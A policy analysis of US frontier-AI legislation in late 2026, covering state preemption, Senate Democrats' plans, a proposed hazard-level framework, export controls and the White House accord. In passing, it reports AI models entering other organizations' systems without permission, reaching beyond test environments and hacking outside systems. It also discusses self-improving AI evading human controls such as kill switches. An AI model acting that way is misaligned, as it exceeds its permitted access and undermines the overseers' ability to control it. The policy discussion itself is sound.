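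The second argument is that states provide protection when federal enforcement is weak. A Commerce Secretary who doubts that AI is dangerous can leave good powers unused, and a company with a single regulator has only that one to persuade. Congress could partly address this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as the July bill would have done in some cases. They could then sue over a missing report, but they could not enforce a federal standard that officials had deliberately set low, or make the Secretary issue an emergency order. How well states would do the job is also uncertain, since California has not yet published figures on its first year of incident reports.

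Finally, states can respond to risks that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law. California's legislature, for example, can widen its definition of an incident next session to cover cases like the OpenAI hack, whereas Congress passed none of the bills it discussed over the summer and autumn. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy", which try different approaches so that others can copy what works. A ceiling would stop states from trying most of these approaches.

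This view has Republican supporters as well as Democratic ones. Celeste Maloy wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, whom Gizmodo calls a vocal critic of AI, has proposed a Citizen Bill of Rights for AI. Unions, civil society groups, and some industry groups also opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

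The most serious objection to a floor concerns democracy rather than cost. If a developer can sell only one version of its model, California's legislature may in practice decide what people in Texas can use, and Texans can't vote that legislature out. Supporters of a floor tend not to address this because they expect the strictest state's rule to be a good one. They might feel differently if a large state required models to follow its views on political speech.

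### A federal floor for health records

Congress has used both approaches before. One example of a floor is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), under which federal privacy rules override contrary state laws unless the state law protects patients more strictly. The federal rules give a hospital up to 60 days after discovering a breach of patients' records to notify them, while California allows its hospitals 15 business days. A hospital chain that operates in California and Nevada can use the shorter deadline everywhere or keep two procedures.

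Hospitals have been able to follow both the federal privacy rules and state law since 2003, but differences between the laws have caused trouble. RTI International, a research institute, reviewed practice in 33 states and Puerto Rico for the federal government in *Privacy and Security Solutions for Interoperable Health Information Exchange* (2007). It found that differences in state laws, and in how people interpreted the federal rules, made it harder for hospitals to exchange records electronically. A record sent between states has to satisfy both states' consent rules.

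Most frontier AI duties don't have that feature. Cedar would send reports to several governments, but it wouldn't need one state's permission each time it dealt with a customer in another. HIPAA therefore supports the claim that companies can operate under a floor on incident reporting. It also suggests Congress should be more careful with any state rule that governs how companies share information with each other, such as warnings about a stolen model.

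### A federal ceiling for mortgages

Around 2000, several states passed predatory-lending laws, which banned or limited mortgages with abusive terms. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks from most such laws. It argued that national banks needed uniform rules and that expert federal examiners already supervised them, reasons similar to the current case for a ceiling. State-chartered lenders generally still had to obey the state laws, so economists could compare the two groups.

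*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), by Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani, compared places where national banks had larger or smaller market shares, in states with and without these laws. The exemption increased annual lending by about 11 percent from 2004 to 2006. House prices and employment in local services also grew faster. Lending, prices and employment then fell sharply, and more borrowers missed payments in the bust than would have without the exemption. In 2010 Congress narrowed the regulator's power to override state consumer laws.

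The evidence partly supports both sides. The ceiling reduced a burden on business, and the economy grew faster for a few years, as its supporters would have predicted. But the federal supervisors did not make up for the protections they had removed, even though they had far more staff and experience than any AI regulator will have at first. The early figures looked good, so an official in 2005 would have had little reason to think the policy was failing. An AI regulator would have the same problem if a ceiling let companies move faster and the accidents came later.

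Mortgages are only one case, and the lending boom had many other causes. A strict federal rule might have worked much better as a ceiling. The June draft and the July bill offered more in exchange for overriding state law than the bank regulator did, and the Trahan revision would offer even more. Some people who now want a floor might accept a ceiling if the federal law were that strong and they trusted officials to enforce it.

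ARI's framework suggests a compromise of this kind, with narrow, conditional preemption. This is softer than the coalition letter ARI signed in September, which demanded a floor. One condition could be that a federal duty must be in force before the matching state duty lapses, which is easy to verify. Making preemption depend on adequate federal enforcement would be much harder, because someone would have to decide when enforcement had become inadequate. The Commerce Department would be unlikely to rule against itself, and a court would struggle to tell a regulator that had found few problems from one that had stopped looking.

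## Senate Democrats prepare for the majority, November to December 2026

Senate Democrats spent the four weeks after the November election choosing a leader and working out what to do about AI. The senators who published plans mostly wanted outside experts to evaluate frontier models. They had more trouble deciding who in Congress should oversee AI, because a new AI committee would compete with the existing committees that Democrats were about to chair.

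### The election result

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, up from 47 (Kight, 2026, *Schumer reelected as Senate Dem leader*). The gains include seats in Texas, Kansas and Mississippi. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is the incoming Speaker of the House (MPR News, 2026, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*). The change of Speaker alone improves the chances of both House plans, since Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker, preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves.

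AI clearly mattered to voters, but it is harder to tell which AI issues did. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56 percent of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combines two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of a rogue model would have given the same answer. The other election figures they cite are all about data centers. For example, 76 percent of voters opposed building a new one in their community, and voters favored restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

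Polls about AI itself show growing unease. The Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 52 percent in June 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent wanted the country to establish safety guardrails, though "guardrails" could mean anything from age checks to a ban. Senators can fairly claim that the public wants them to act, but no poll shows whether voters would prefer licensed private evaluators or government ones. John Hickenlooper, who had just won reelection in Colorado, called the result "not a mandate" and "more of a to-do list, almost an audition" (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

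### The contest for majority leader

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on 12 November that he would run against Chuck Schumer of New York, who had led the Senate Democrats for nearly a decade. Progressive groups that wanted to replace Schumer backed Van Hollen. The party had not had a contested election for Senate leader since 1994.

The contest was mainly about who should speak for the party, and the two men agree on most issues. But the Senate's slowness on AI was a good example of what Van Hollen thought was wrong with the chamber. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that it "moves like a glacier compared to the rushing stream" of AI risks. He wanted to change the Senate's rules so that more bipartisan bills would get a vote.

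A change like that could matter a lot for AI, because the majority leader decides which bills the Senate takes up and can leave one waiting for years even if it has sponsors from both parties. It would also be hard to make, because ending debate on a change to the standing rules takes two thirds of the senators voting, more than an ordinary bill needs. A simple majority can get around this by voting to reinterpret a rule, and both parties have done so to confirm nominees, but many senators dislike the method.

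Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December. The count, 38 votes to 12, comes from two people who spoke to ABC News for *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Only six senators and senators-elect had publicly supported Van Hollen, so about half of his votes came from colleagues who had not publicly backed him. The votes total 50, and it is unclear whether the other six members of the incoming majority were absent or abstained.

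Some senators were bargaining over committee seats and others were judging Schumer's record of winning elections, so the result was not a vote on AI policy. When Schumer and Van Hollen appeared together afterward, the remarks ABC News quoted were about party unity and the economy. Still, Schumer will now decide what the Senate takes up in 2027, so his plans for AI matter more than Van Hollen's.

### Hickenlooper's letter

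Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates on 19 November, while they were still seeking votes. In the letter, which Hickenlooper's Senate office (2026) released, he asked for policies that would support "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem". The phrase suggests a market of private evaluators, as in the July bill, more than government staff inside the companies. He did not say whether developers would have to use third-party evaluators.

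Hickenlooper also wanted the next leader to deal with the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to set clear rules that hold companies accountable. The letter contains no standards, penalties or deadlines, which is normal for a letter to party leaders. He also wanted the Senate to look at how to promote open-source innovation, a request that may prove awkward because the SAFE AI Act's power to block releases could discourage such innovation.

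His most far-reaching suggestion was to consider banning recursive self-improvement. He had been less definite three days earlier, when he told a Fortune conference, "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited." Gioino reports that in September more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion".

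Such a ban is difficult to write. AI companies already use their models to speed up their research, so a law against using any model to improve its successor would prohibit much of their daily work. If the law prohibited only research without human involvement, Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue over three years, could comply by paying someone to approve each step without reading it. A workable ban would have to specify how much the human must understand, and the right amount would change as the models did, so the SAFE AI Act's approach of letting CAISI set the required level of oversight is probably better than a fixed prohibition.

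Finally, Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology. Other Democrats had already proposed one. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Schumer and the Republican leader, John Thune, asking for a bipartisan select committee from the start of the next Congress. He was responding to a report that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and warned of an industrywide rush to build AI that can improve itself, according to his Senate office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar proposal on 29 September, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026).

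Gallego and Luján both emphasized that the committee should be bipartisan. Hickenlooper, writing to fellow Democrats, argued that the committee would help position them "as the party Americans trust". That argument may have been a good way to persuade Schumer and Van Hollen, but it gives Republicans a reason to suspect that the committee would be a campaign platform.

### The two answers

Van Hollen replied on 23 November with a three-part plan, which Giella describes. He would first move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, including one requiring independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and one making developers liable for the risks they create. He would also set up a joint committee with the House and strengthen oversight by existing committees.

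His version of the first part was stricter than Hickenlooper's in that he wanted the evaluations to be mandatory. He was narrower on recursive self-improvement, which he would prohibit only where it could allow AI agents to evade human controls such as kill switches. This would leave routine uses of AI in research alone, but someone would have to predict whether a model that did not exist yet would be able to evade its controls. Companies and regulators could easily disagree, and the model would already be running by the time they had evidence.

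Besides frontier safety, Van Hollen's list of bills covered data center costs, export controls and the financing of the AI industry. He also wanted a vote on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop large internet platforms from favoring their own products. That bill has supporters in both parties, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk, and tying it to a safety law would give the largest technology companies another reason to oppose the package.

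He also proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to give its members technical advice. A new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, but Congress never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would mostly take money. In its last years the office had a budget of about $22 million, compared with $15 million for CAISI in 2026. It couldn't test frontier models on its old budget, but it could help senators judge what companies and officials told them, and because it would work for Congress, the president couldn't dictate its conclusions.

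Schumer answered through a spokesperson, who told Newsweek that the senator had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda. They were preparing "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers, and wanted to "hit the ground running" in January. The statement did not mention a new committee. Schumer was relying on the incoming chairs to develop the agenda, so he probably expected their committees to write the bills too.

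Van Hollen would have started with bills that already had sponsors in both parties, so the Senate could have passed one without waiting for the others. A comprehensive bill takes longer to write and gives each opponent more to object to, but it allows trades. Democrats will need some Republican votes even with 56 seats, and a Republican who dislikes mandatory testing might accept it in return for something else in the package.

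### What a new committee could do

A select committee belongs to one chamber, and a joint committee has members from both. Either kind can hold hearings and publish reports, and Congress can give either the power to demand documents and testimony. The measure that creates the committee determines whether it can also send bills to the floor.

| | Select committee | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree to create it | The Senate alone, by resolution | Both chambers, by a shared resolution or a law |
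| Members | Senators | Senators and representatives |
| Can it send bills to the floor? | Only if the resolution allows it | Only if the founding measure allows it, which is rare |
| A committee that could | Intelligence, created in 1976 | Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977 |
| A committee that cannot | Aging, created in 1961 | Economic, created in 1946 |

The president has no role in creating a select committee. But senators can debate the resolution at length, so a determined minority could delay it as it could delay a bill. Schumer could try to include it in the agreement on committee seats that the parties normally reach at the start of a Congress. That agreement can also take time. In 2021 an evenly divided Senate did not approve one until 3 February.

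The Intelligence Committee is the best precedent for a powerful AI committee. The Senate created it after investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies, and gave it authority over bills that several standing committees had shared. The Senate reserved seats for some members of those committees to reassure them. The majority party gets only one more seat than the minority, regardless of the split in the full Senate, which makes it hard for one party to use the committee as a campaign platform.

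But intelligence agencies are much easier to list than uses of AI. As Van Hollen pointed out, AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. A committee with authority over all of it could claim bills on medical devices, copyright and weapons, and nearly every chair would have a reason to object. A committee with authority only over catastrophic risk from frontier models would take much less jurisdiction from other committees, and most of that would come from the Commerce Committee.

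Maria Cantwell would normally become that committee's chair in January. In October she published a framework of six principles for federal AI law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that the framework calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasizes the role of federal testing. Cantwell could reasonably question why the Senate should move the subject to a new committee just as she gained the power to act on it.

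Hickenlooper, who also sits on the Commerce Committee, tried to meet this concern in his letter by suggesting that a select committee "could complement" the existing ones. A select committee could do that most easily if it could investigate but not write bills. The House tried this in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi set up a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, objected to losing control of the subject, so the new committee got no power over legislation. Its chair, Edward Markey, spent two years holding hearings and then helped write a major climate bill, which went through Dingell's old committee. The hearings may well have improved the bill, and the House passed it in 2009, but it didn't have enough support in the Senate and never came to a vote there.

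A select committee would also give visible roles to several Democrats who want to advance. MPR News reported that some worried during the leadership contest that they had few chances to do so while Schumer stayed in office. Creating such roles is a poor reason to form a committee, but it could help Schumer get the votes for one.

Both chambers must eventually pass the same text, and Van Hollen's joint committee might help them avoid writing incompatible bills if senators and representatives heard the same witnesses and negotiated from the start. He wanted the committee to help develop bipartisan legislation, which it could do without the power to send a bill to the floor. Without that power, a standing committee in each chamber would have to take up its proposals.

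The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did have that power. It handled nearly all nuclear legislation for three decades, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. Its members came to know the subject very well, but they also became strong promoters of nuclear power, and critics complained that the committee protected the industry and the commission it was supposed to watch. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. A single AI committee would face a similar danger, because companies would know which members to lobby.

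Congress can guarantee a vote on a joint committee's proposal. In 2011 it created a joint committee to reduce the federal deficit, with six members from each party, and promised that both chambers would vote on the committee's bill without amendments or a filibuster. This procedure would have addressed Van Hollen's complaint about the glacial pace. But the members could not agree on a bill, so neither chamber voted.

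Any new committee would also need time to hire staff and prepare. The Senate created its Watergate committee on 7 February 1973, and the public hearings began 14 weeks later, on 17 May. At the same pace, an AI committee created on 1 February 2027 would start its main hearings in mid-May. If Democrats want a law in the first months of the new Congress, they are better off using the existing committees, which already have several drafts to work from. A select committee is better suited to overseeing the companies and the regulator in later years. The Senate could create one in January without delaying any bill.

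### The closed forums of 2023

Schumer has tried to organize the Senate's work on AI before. In 2023, as majority leader, he held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the public and the press, where senators met people from industry, civil rights groups, unions and universities. In May 2024 he published a policy roadmap with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

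The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, recommended that Congress spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, according to an Associated Press story carried by DRG News (2024). They did not write a bill, and in their roadmap they left it to the standing committees to consider the proposals and seek further advice from outside experts.

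Critics objected at the time that technology executives dominated the guest list, as Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* reported. Hickok and Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, renewed the criticism on 30 November 2026, the day before the leadership vote. They had written to Schumer in June 2023 asking him to open the meetings and publish the materials. They now argued that the forums' report covered funding at length but guardrails only briefly, and mentioned data centers only once.

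They also thought the closed meetings were partly why bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data all stalled while Schumer was leader. In their view, public hearings would have helped people understand why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Both explanations could be partly right, but the closed meetings were probably not the main cause, since plenty of bills die after well-attended public hearings.

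Their complaint about the missing record is more convincing. A senator elected in November 2026 has no comprehensive official record of what the executives promised in 2023, so the Senate can't easily hold them to it. That is a drawback even if, as defenders of private meetings usually argue, privacy lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment and executives speak frankly.

Senate rules require committees to meet in public unless members vote to close a session for a listed reason, such as national security. Schumer could avoid that rule in 2023 because the forums were not committee hearings. The rule would apply to a select committee and to the standing committees, but not to private talks between Schumer and the incoming chairs. If those talks produce a finished bill in January, the same critics will have good reason to ask for hearings before a vote. Ted Cruz, who objected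 in September to legislating "in a closed manner", might also ask for them.

In September 2026 Schumer asked the administration for a classified briefing for all senators, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He wanted to know how officials test frontier models before release, how they keep advanced chips from reaching China and how they would defend hospitals, power grids and other services against attacks that use AI. Officials could not answer all of that in public without helping an attacker. But they could publish the general rules for testing a model, and Schumer complained that they had not.

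### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, appeared in mid-November. It would regulate frontier models much as the government already regulates nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards, and federal examiners inside the companies would check that the safeguards were in place.

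The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST would set them with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies, and publish them within six months. That would be very fast, given that NIST alone took about 18 months to get from its first request for comments, in July 2021, to a voluntary guide to managing AI risk, in January 2023.

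The scale is modeled on the biosafety system for laboratories and the Energy Department's system for nuclear facilities. At biosafety level 1, scientists work with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and need only basic precautions. At level 4, they work with agents such as the Ebola virus, in sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. The Energy Department's system sorts nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold.

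Both systems depend on knowing what is in the building. A laboratory knows that it has Ebola in the freezer, and a nuclear facility can weigh its plutonium. A developer has to infer what a model can do from tests, which may miss something, and a model's abilities can also change after training. Suppose that level 3 began where a model could give a beginner useful help with a pathogen, and that models at that level had to stay on isolated computers. The invented company Birch tests a model in March and places it at level 2. In June someone builds a tool that lets the same model search the scientific literature much better. The model now belongs at level 3, but Birch has already kept its weights on ordinary servers for three months.

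Hazard levels are still a reasonable idea. Some companies already use their own, including Anthropic, which based its safety levels loosely on the biosafety system. A common scale would stop each company from deciding where the dangerous levels begin. But officials would need to set the boundaries cautiously and require new tests whenever a model gained a significant new tool.

The resident examiners resemble the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft. The examiners would have full access to a company's facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. Their work would cover only national security, and the proposal excludes content moderation and business decisions. That limit might reassure Republicans who fear that a regulator would police political speech. It could also cause disputes, since releasing a model early is a business decision that may also be a security risk.

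The proposal is vaguer about what happens when an examiner finds a problem. It does not give officials the power to order a correction or stop a model. Its penalties apply to AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies would have to test their systems independently and tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. A company could face civil liability for harm if it knowingly concealed a serious risk, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented what its system could do.

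Those rules address a gap in the law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about. A company that hides a known danger can therefore already lose this protection, but one that never looked for dangers can keep it because it has none to disclose. The framework would reach a company that ignored warning signs but not one that was merely careless, even though it criticizes existing law for protecting companies from risks "they should have anticipated".

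### Sanders's pause and the remaining conflicts

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted to go much further than any of these plans. Newsweek reported that he called AI a national emergency and urged both chambers to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. His declaration has no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency under federal law, but Congress could enact a pause.

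| | Outside checks | Self-improving AI | Liability | New body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickenlooper's letter | Third-party evaluation | Consider a ban | "Clear rules", no details | Select committee |
| Van Hollen's plan | Mandatory independent evaluation | Ban it where it could defeat human controls | Developers liable for the risks they create | Joint committee, and a revived technology office |
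| Unsigned framework | Resident federal examiners | No specific rule, but hazard levels cover loss of control | For concealment and recklessness in defense work | None in Congress |

The first three programs overlap enough that one bill could include most of them. For example, the government could set hazard levels and let private evaluators check models at the lower levels while its own examiners handled the most dangerous ones. This would take fewer federal specialists than assigning an examiner to every frontier model.

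A pause is harder to combine with the other proposals, because evaluators and examiners are meant to let development continue safely. Hickenlooper wants American frontier AI to be "the best in the world" and told the Fortune conference that it was good for the companies to push as fast as they could. His possible ban on recursive self-improvement would slow one kind of research, whereas Sanders would stop all development of advanced models. Sanders supported Van Hollen for leader, but Van Hollen's plan did not include a pause either.

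The obvious objection to an American pause is that China could keep developing AI. Van Hollen has pushed the White House to negotiate tougher AI guardrails with China, and an agreement would weaken that objection if each country could verify the other's compliance. Until such an agreement exists, fewer senators are likely to support a pause than a testing law.

State law could divide Democrats more than their November plans suggest. Neither Hickenlooper's letter nor the unsigned framework mentions the issue, although Cantwell and Amy Klobuchar took different positions on it during the September talks. Schumer's comprehensive bill will have to settle the question.

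## The defense bill, the White House accord and the votes needed for a law

Democrats do not control either chamber until January, so Republican leaders decide what Congress votes on before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. As of 6 December, four weeks remained, hardly enough time for a frontier safety bill to get through committee and both chambers. Such a bill could still become law as part of a larger one, most obviously the annual defense bill. In early December, negotiators on that bill were adding limits on sales of AI chips to China but did not appear to be adding safety duties for developers.

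### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the armed forces and authorizes their spending for the year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), so members attach unrelated measures to it. A measure that leaders would never give its own floor vote can pass as part of the NDAA, and at the final vote opponents can stop it only by voting against the whole bill. The 2025 bill included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). That proposal had 175 cosponsors in the House, so its main obstacle was probably a lack of floor time rather than a lack of support.

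By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the new bill, while the Senate's was still the text from its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Leaders of the two chambers negotiate a single text, mostly in private, and each chamber then votes on it with little chance to change it. The chip controls began as three separate bills, so they would become part of the defense bill only if the negotiators agreed to add them.

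The most important of the three chip bills is the AI Overwatch Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has championed. As Faisal describes it, the bill would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class processors to China or certain other countries for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation newer than the H200, which the government lets Chinese customers buy case by case.

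On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The leaders expected to release the text within days. Negotiators could still drop the measures from the final text, as they did in 2025 with a chip export measure that the Senate had put in its defense bill.

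In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Representative Todd Tiahrt, a Kansas Republican, had called for a defense bill without the chip measures because he thought they would harm the American chip industry. Opponents of such measures usually argue that lost sales leave less money for research and that Chinese customers turn to Chinese suppliers. Supporters answer that computing power is Chinese developers' scarcest resource.

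The chip controls affect the debate over safety law, though they would not require anything of companies that train models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants export controls and better laboratory security to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies", Newsweek reported. If that works, American companies would lose less of their lead during a few weeks of government testing. But an 18-month ban that began in December 2026 could end in June 2028, before most of the SAFE AI Act's duties start. Even if Congress passed that bill by March, those duties would not start until September 2028.

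Scott's role also shows why frontier safety text would be hard to add. He had to agree to the export controls because they fall under the Banking Committee, which he chairs. Rules for AI developers fall under the Commerce Committee, so they would need the agreement of Ted Cruz, who chairs it until January and blocked Mark Warner's bill in September. Cruz would probably want preemption in return, and months of talks had failed to produce that deal.

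Preemption by itself has already failed as an addition to the defense bill. In late 2025 Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to that year's bill but gave up in early December, shortly before President Trump issued his executive order on the subject. The White House (2026) has since proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress has not enacted. Someone could still try to add preemption at the last minute, but no such attempt was publicly known by 6 December.

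Trump has an extra advantage at the end of the session. The president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If a bill reaches him after about 22 December, he can block it by leaving it unsigned, because this Congress will end before the ten days are up and won't be able to override him.

### The accord of 29 September

While Congress was stuck, the administration got promises directly from the companies. Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. No executive from Microsoft or Amazon,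 which also develop large models, signed.

The text fits on one page, with a second for signatures. Under it, each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

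The clause about computer systems responds to the summer's incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord covers training, a stage that Warner's two bills, which provide for access before release, would largely not have covered.

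The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The deadline falls around mid-February.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after the task force met the companies. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to have" an independent committee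 meet by 31 January to review compliance.

A company could meet the December deadlines by assigning some staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan. As Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditor arrives up to a month before the company needs to have minimum standards to audit.

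### What a statute could add

The table compares the accord with the Trahan revision, again assuming that the July bill's terms stand wherever Trahan's office announced no change.

| | White House accord | Trahan revision |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The six that signed | Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger ones |
| Who sets minimum standards | Each company | The Commerce Department |
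| Who picks the outside evaluator | Each company | The government |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The company and the government |
| Incident reports | The task force has told companies to report | A legal duty, within 72 hours |
| If a company refuses to fix a fault | No penalty | Corrective order, civil penalties and court orders |
| When it starts | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Many duties months or years after enactment |

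In the earlier example, the evaluator of Cedar, an invented company, finds that a single employee can copy the weights of its best model. Under the accord, the evaluator would tell the board committee, which should have the fault fixed. If the directors accepted management's view that a second approval would slow the engineers down, the fault could go unfixed, and nobody outside the company would have to be told. Under the Trahan revision, the government would receive the same finding and could order the fix.

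The accord's promises have a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead consumers about their practices, and investors can sue over false statements. But the plaintiff would have to show that a company had broken a specific promise, which is hard when the company writes its own standards.

### The administration's case and the critics' answer

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), he compared the accord to a constitution and presented it as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according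 to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

The best practical argument for the accord is speed. Six of the most important companies are due to have outside auditors within about three months of signing. A statute would take far longer, because Congress would have to pass it, officials would have to write rules, and companies would get time to comply. Voluntary standards are also easier to update as the technology changes. Companies may also tell officials more if officials can't use the information to fine them.

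Critics doubt that the companies will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. A Newsweek commentary, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes, called morality perhaps the last word one might associate with corporate boardrooms. Better evidence for this view came on the day of the signing, when, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team, the accord's second layer, does little good if executives can ignore it. The board committee might help, but only if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

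The record of earlier promises is mixed. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). On average the companies earned about half of the possible points, and less than a fifth for protecting model weights. The scores relied on companies' public disclosures, so a company that secured its weights well without disclosing it would score badly. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, but weak evidence that companies broke them. Outsiders can't tell whether companies are keeping to the accord either.

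The accord can be compared to Responsible Care, a voluntary program the chemical industry set up after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that American members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. In the years they studied, the program had neither outside auditors nor real penalties. The accord also lacks real penalties, but it should do somewhat better because it has outside auditors.

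Not all of the accord's signatories think it is enough. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and the accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. A statute could begin with what the companies have accepted. A company that already pays an outside auditor has less reason to oppose a law requiring one, and more reason to want its competitors to pay for one too.

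### The votes in 2027

Hickenlooper predicted in his letter that Democrats would have at most 56 Senate seats, the number they won. The table assumes that every member votes and Democrats stay united.

| Vote | Total needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
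| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 218 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 218 | At most 72 |

Each Democratic House seat above 218 reduces the number of Republicans needed for an override by one. Even with the 257 seats they won in their 2008 landslide, Democrats would need 33 Republicans. In either chamber, an override takes two thirds of the members voting, so absences can lower the number of votes needed. If three Republican senators were absent, 65 votes would be enough and Democrats would need nine Republicans. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes however many senators are present.

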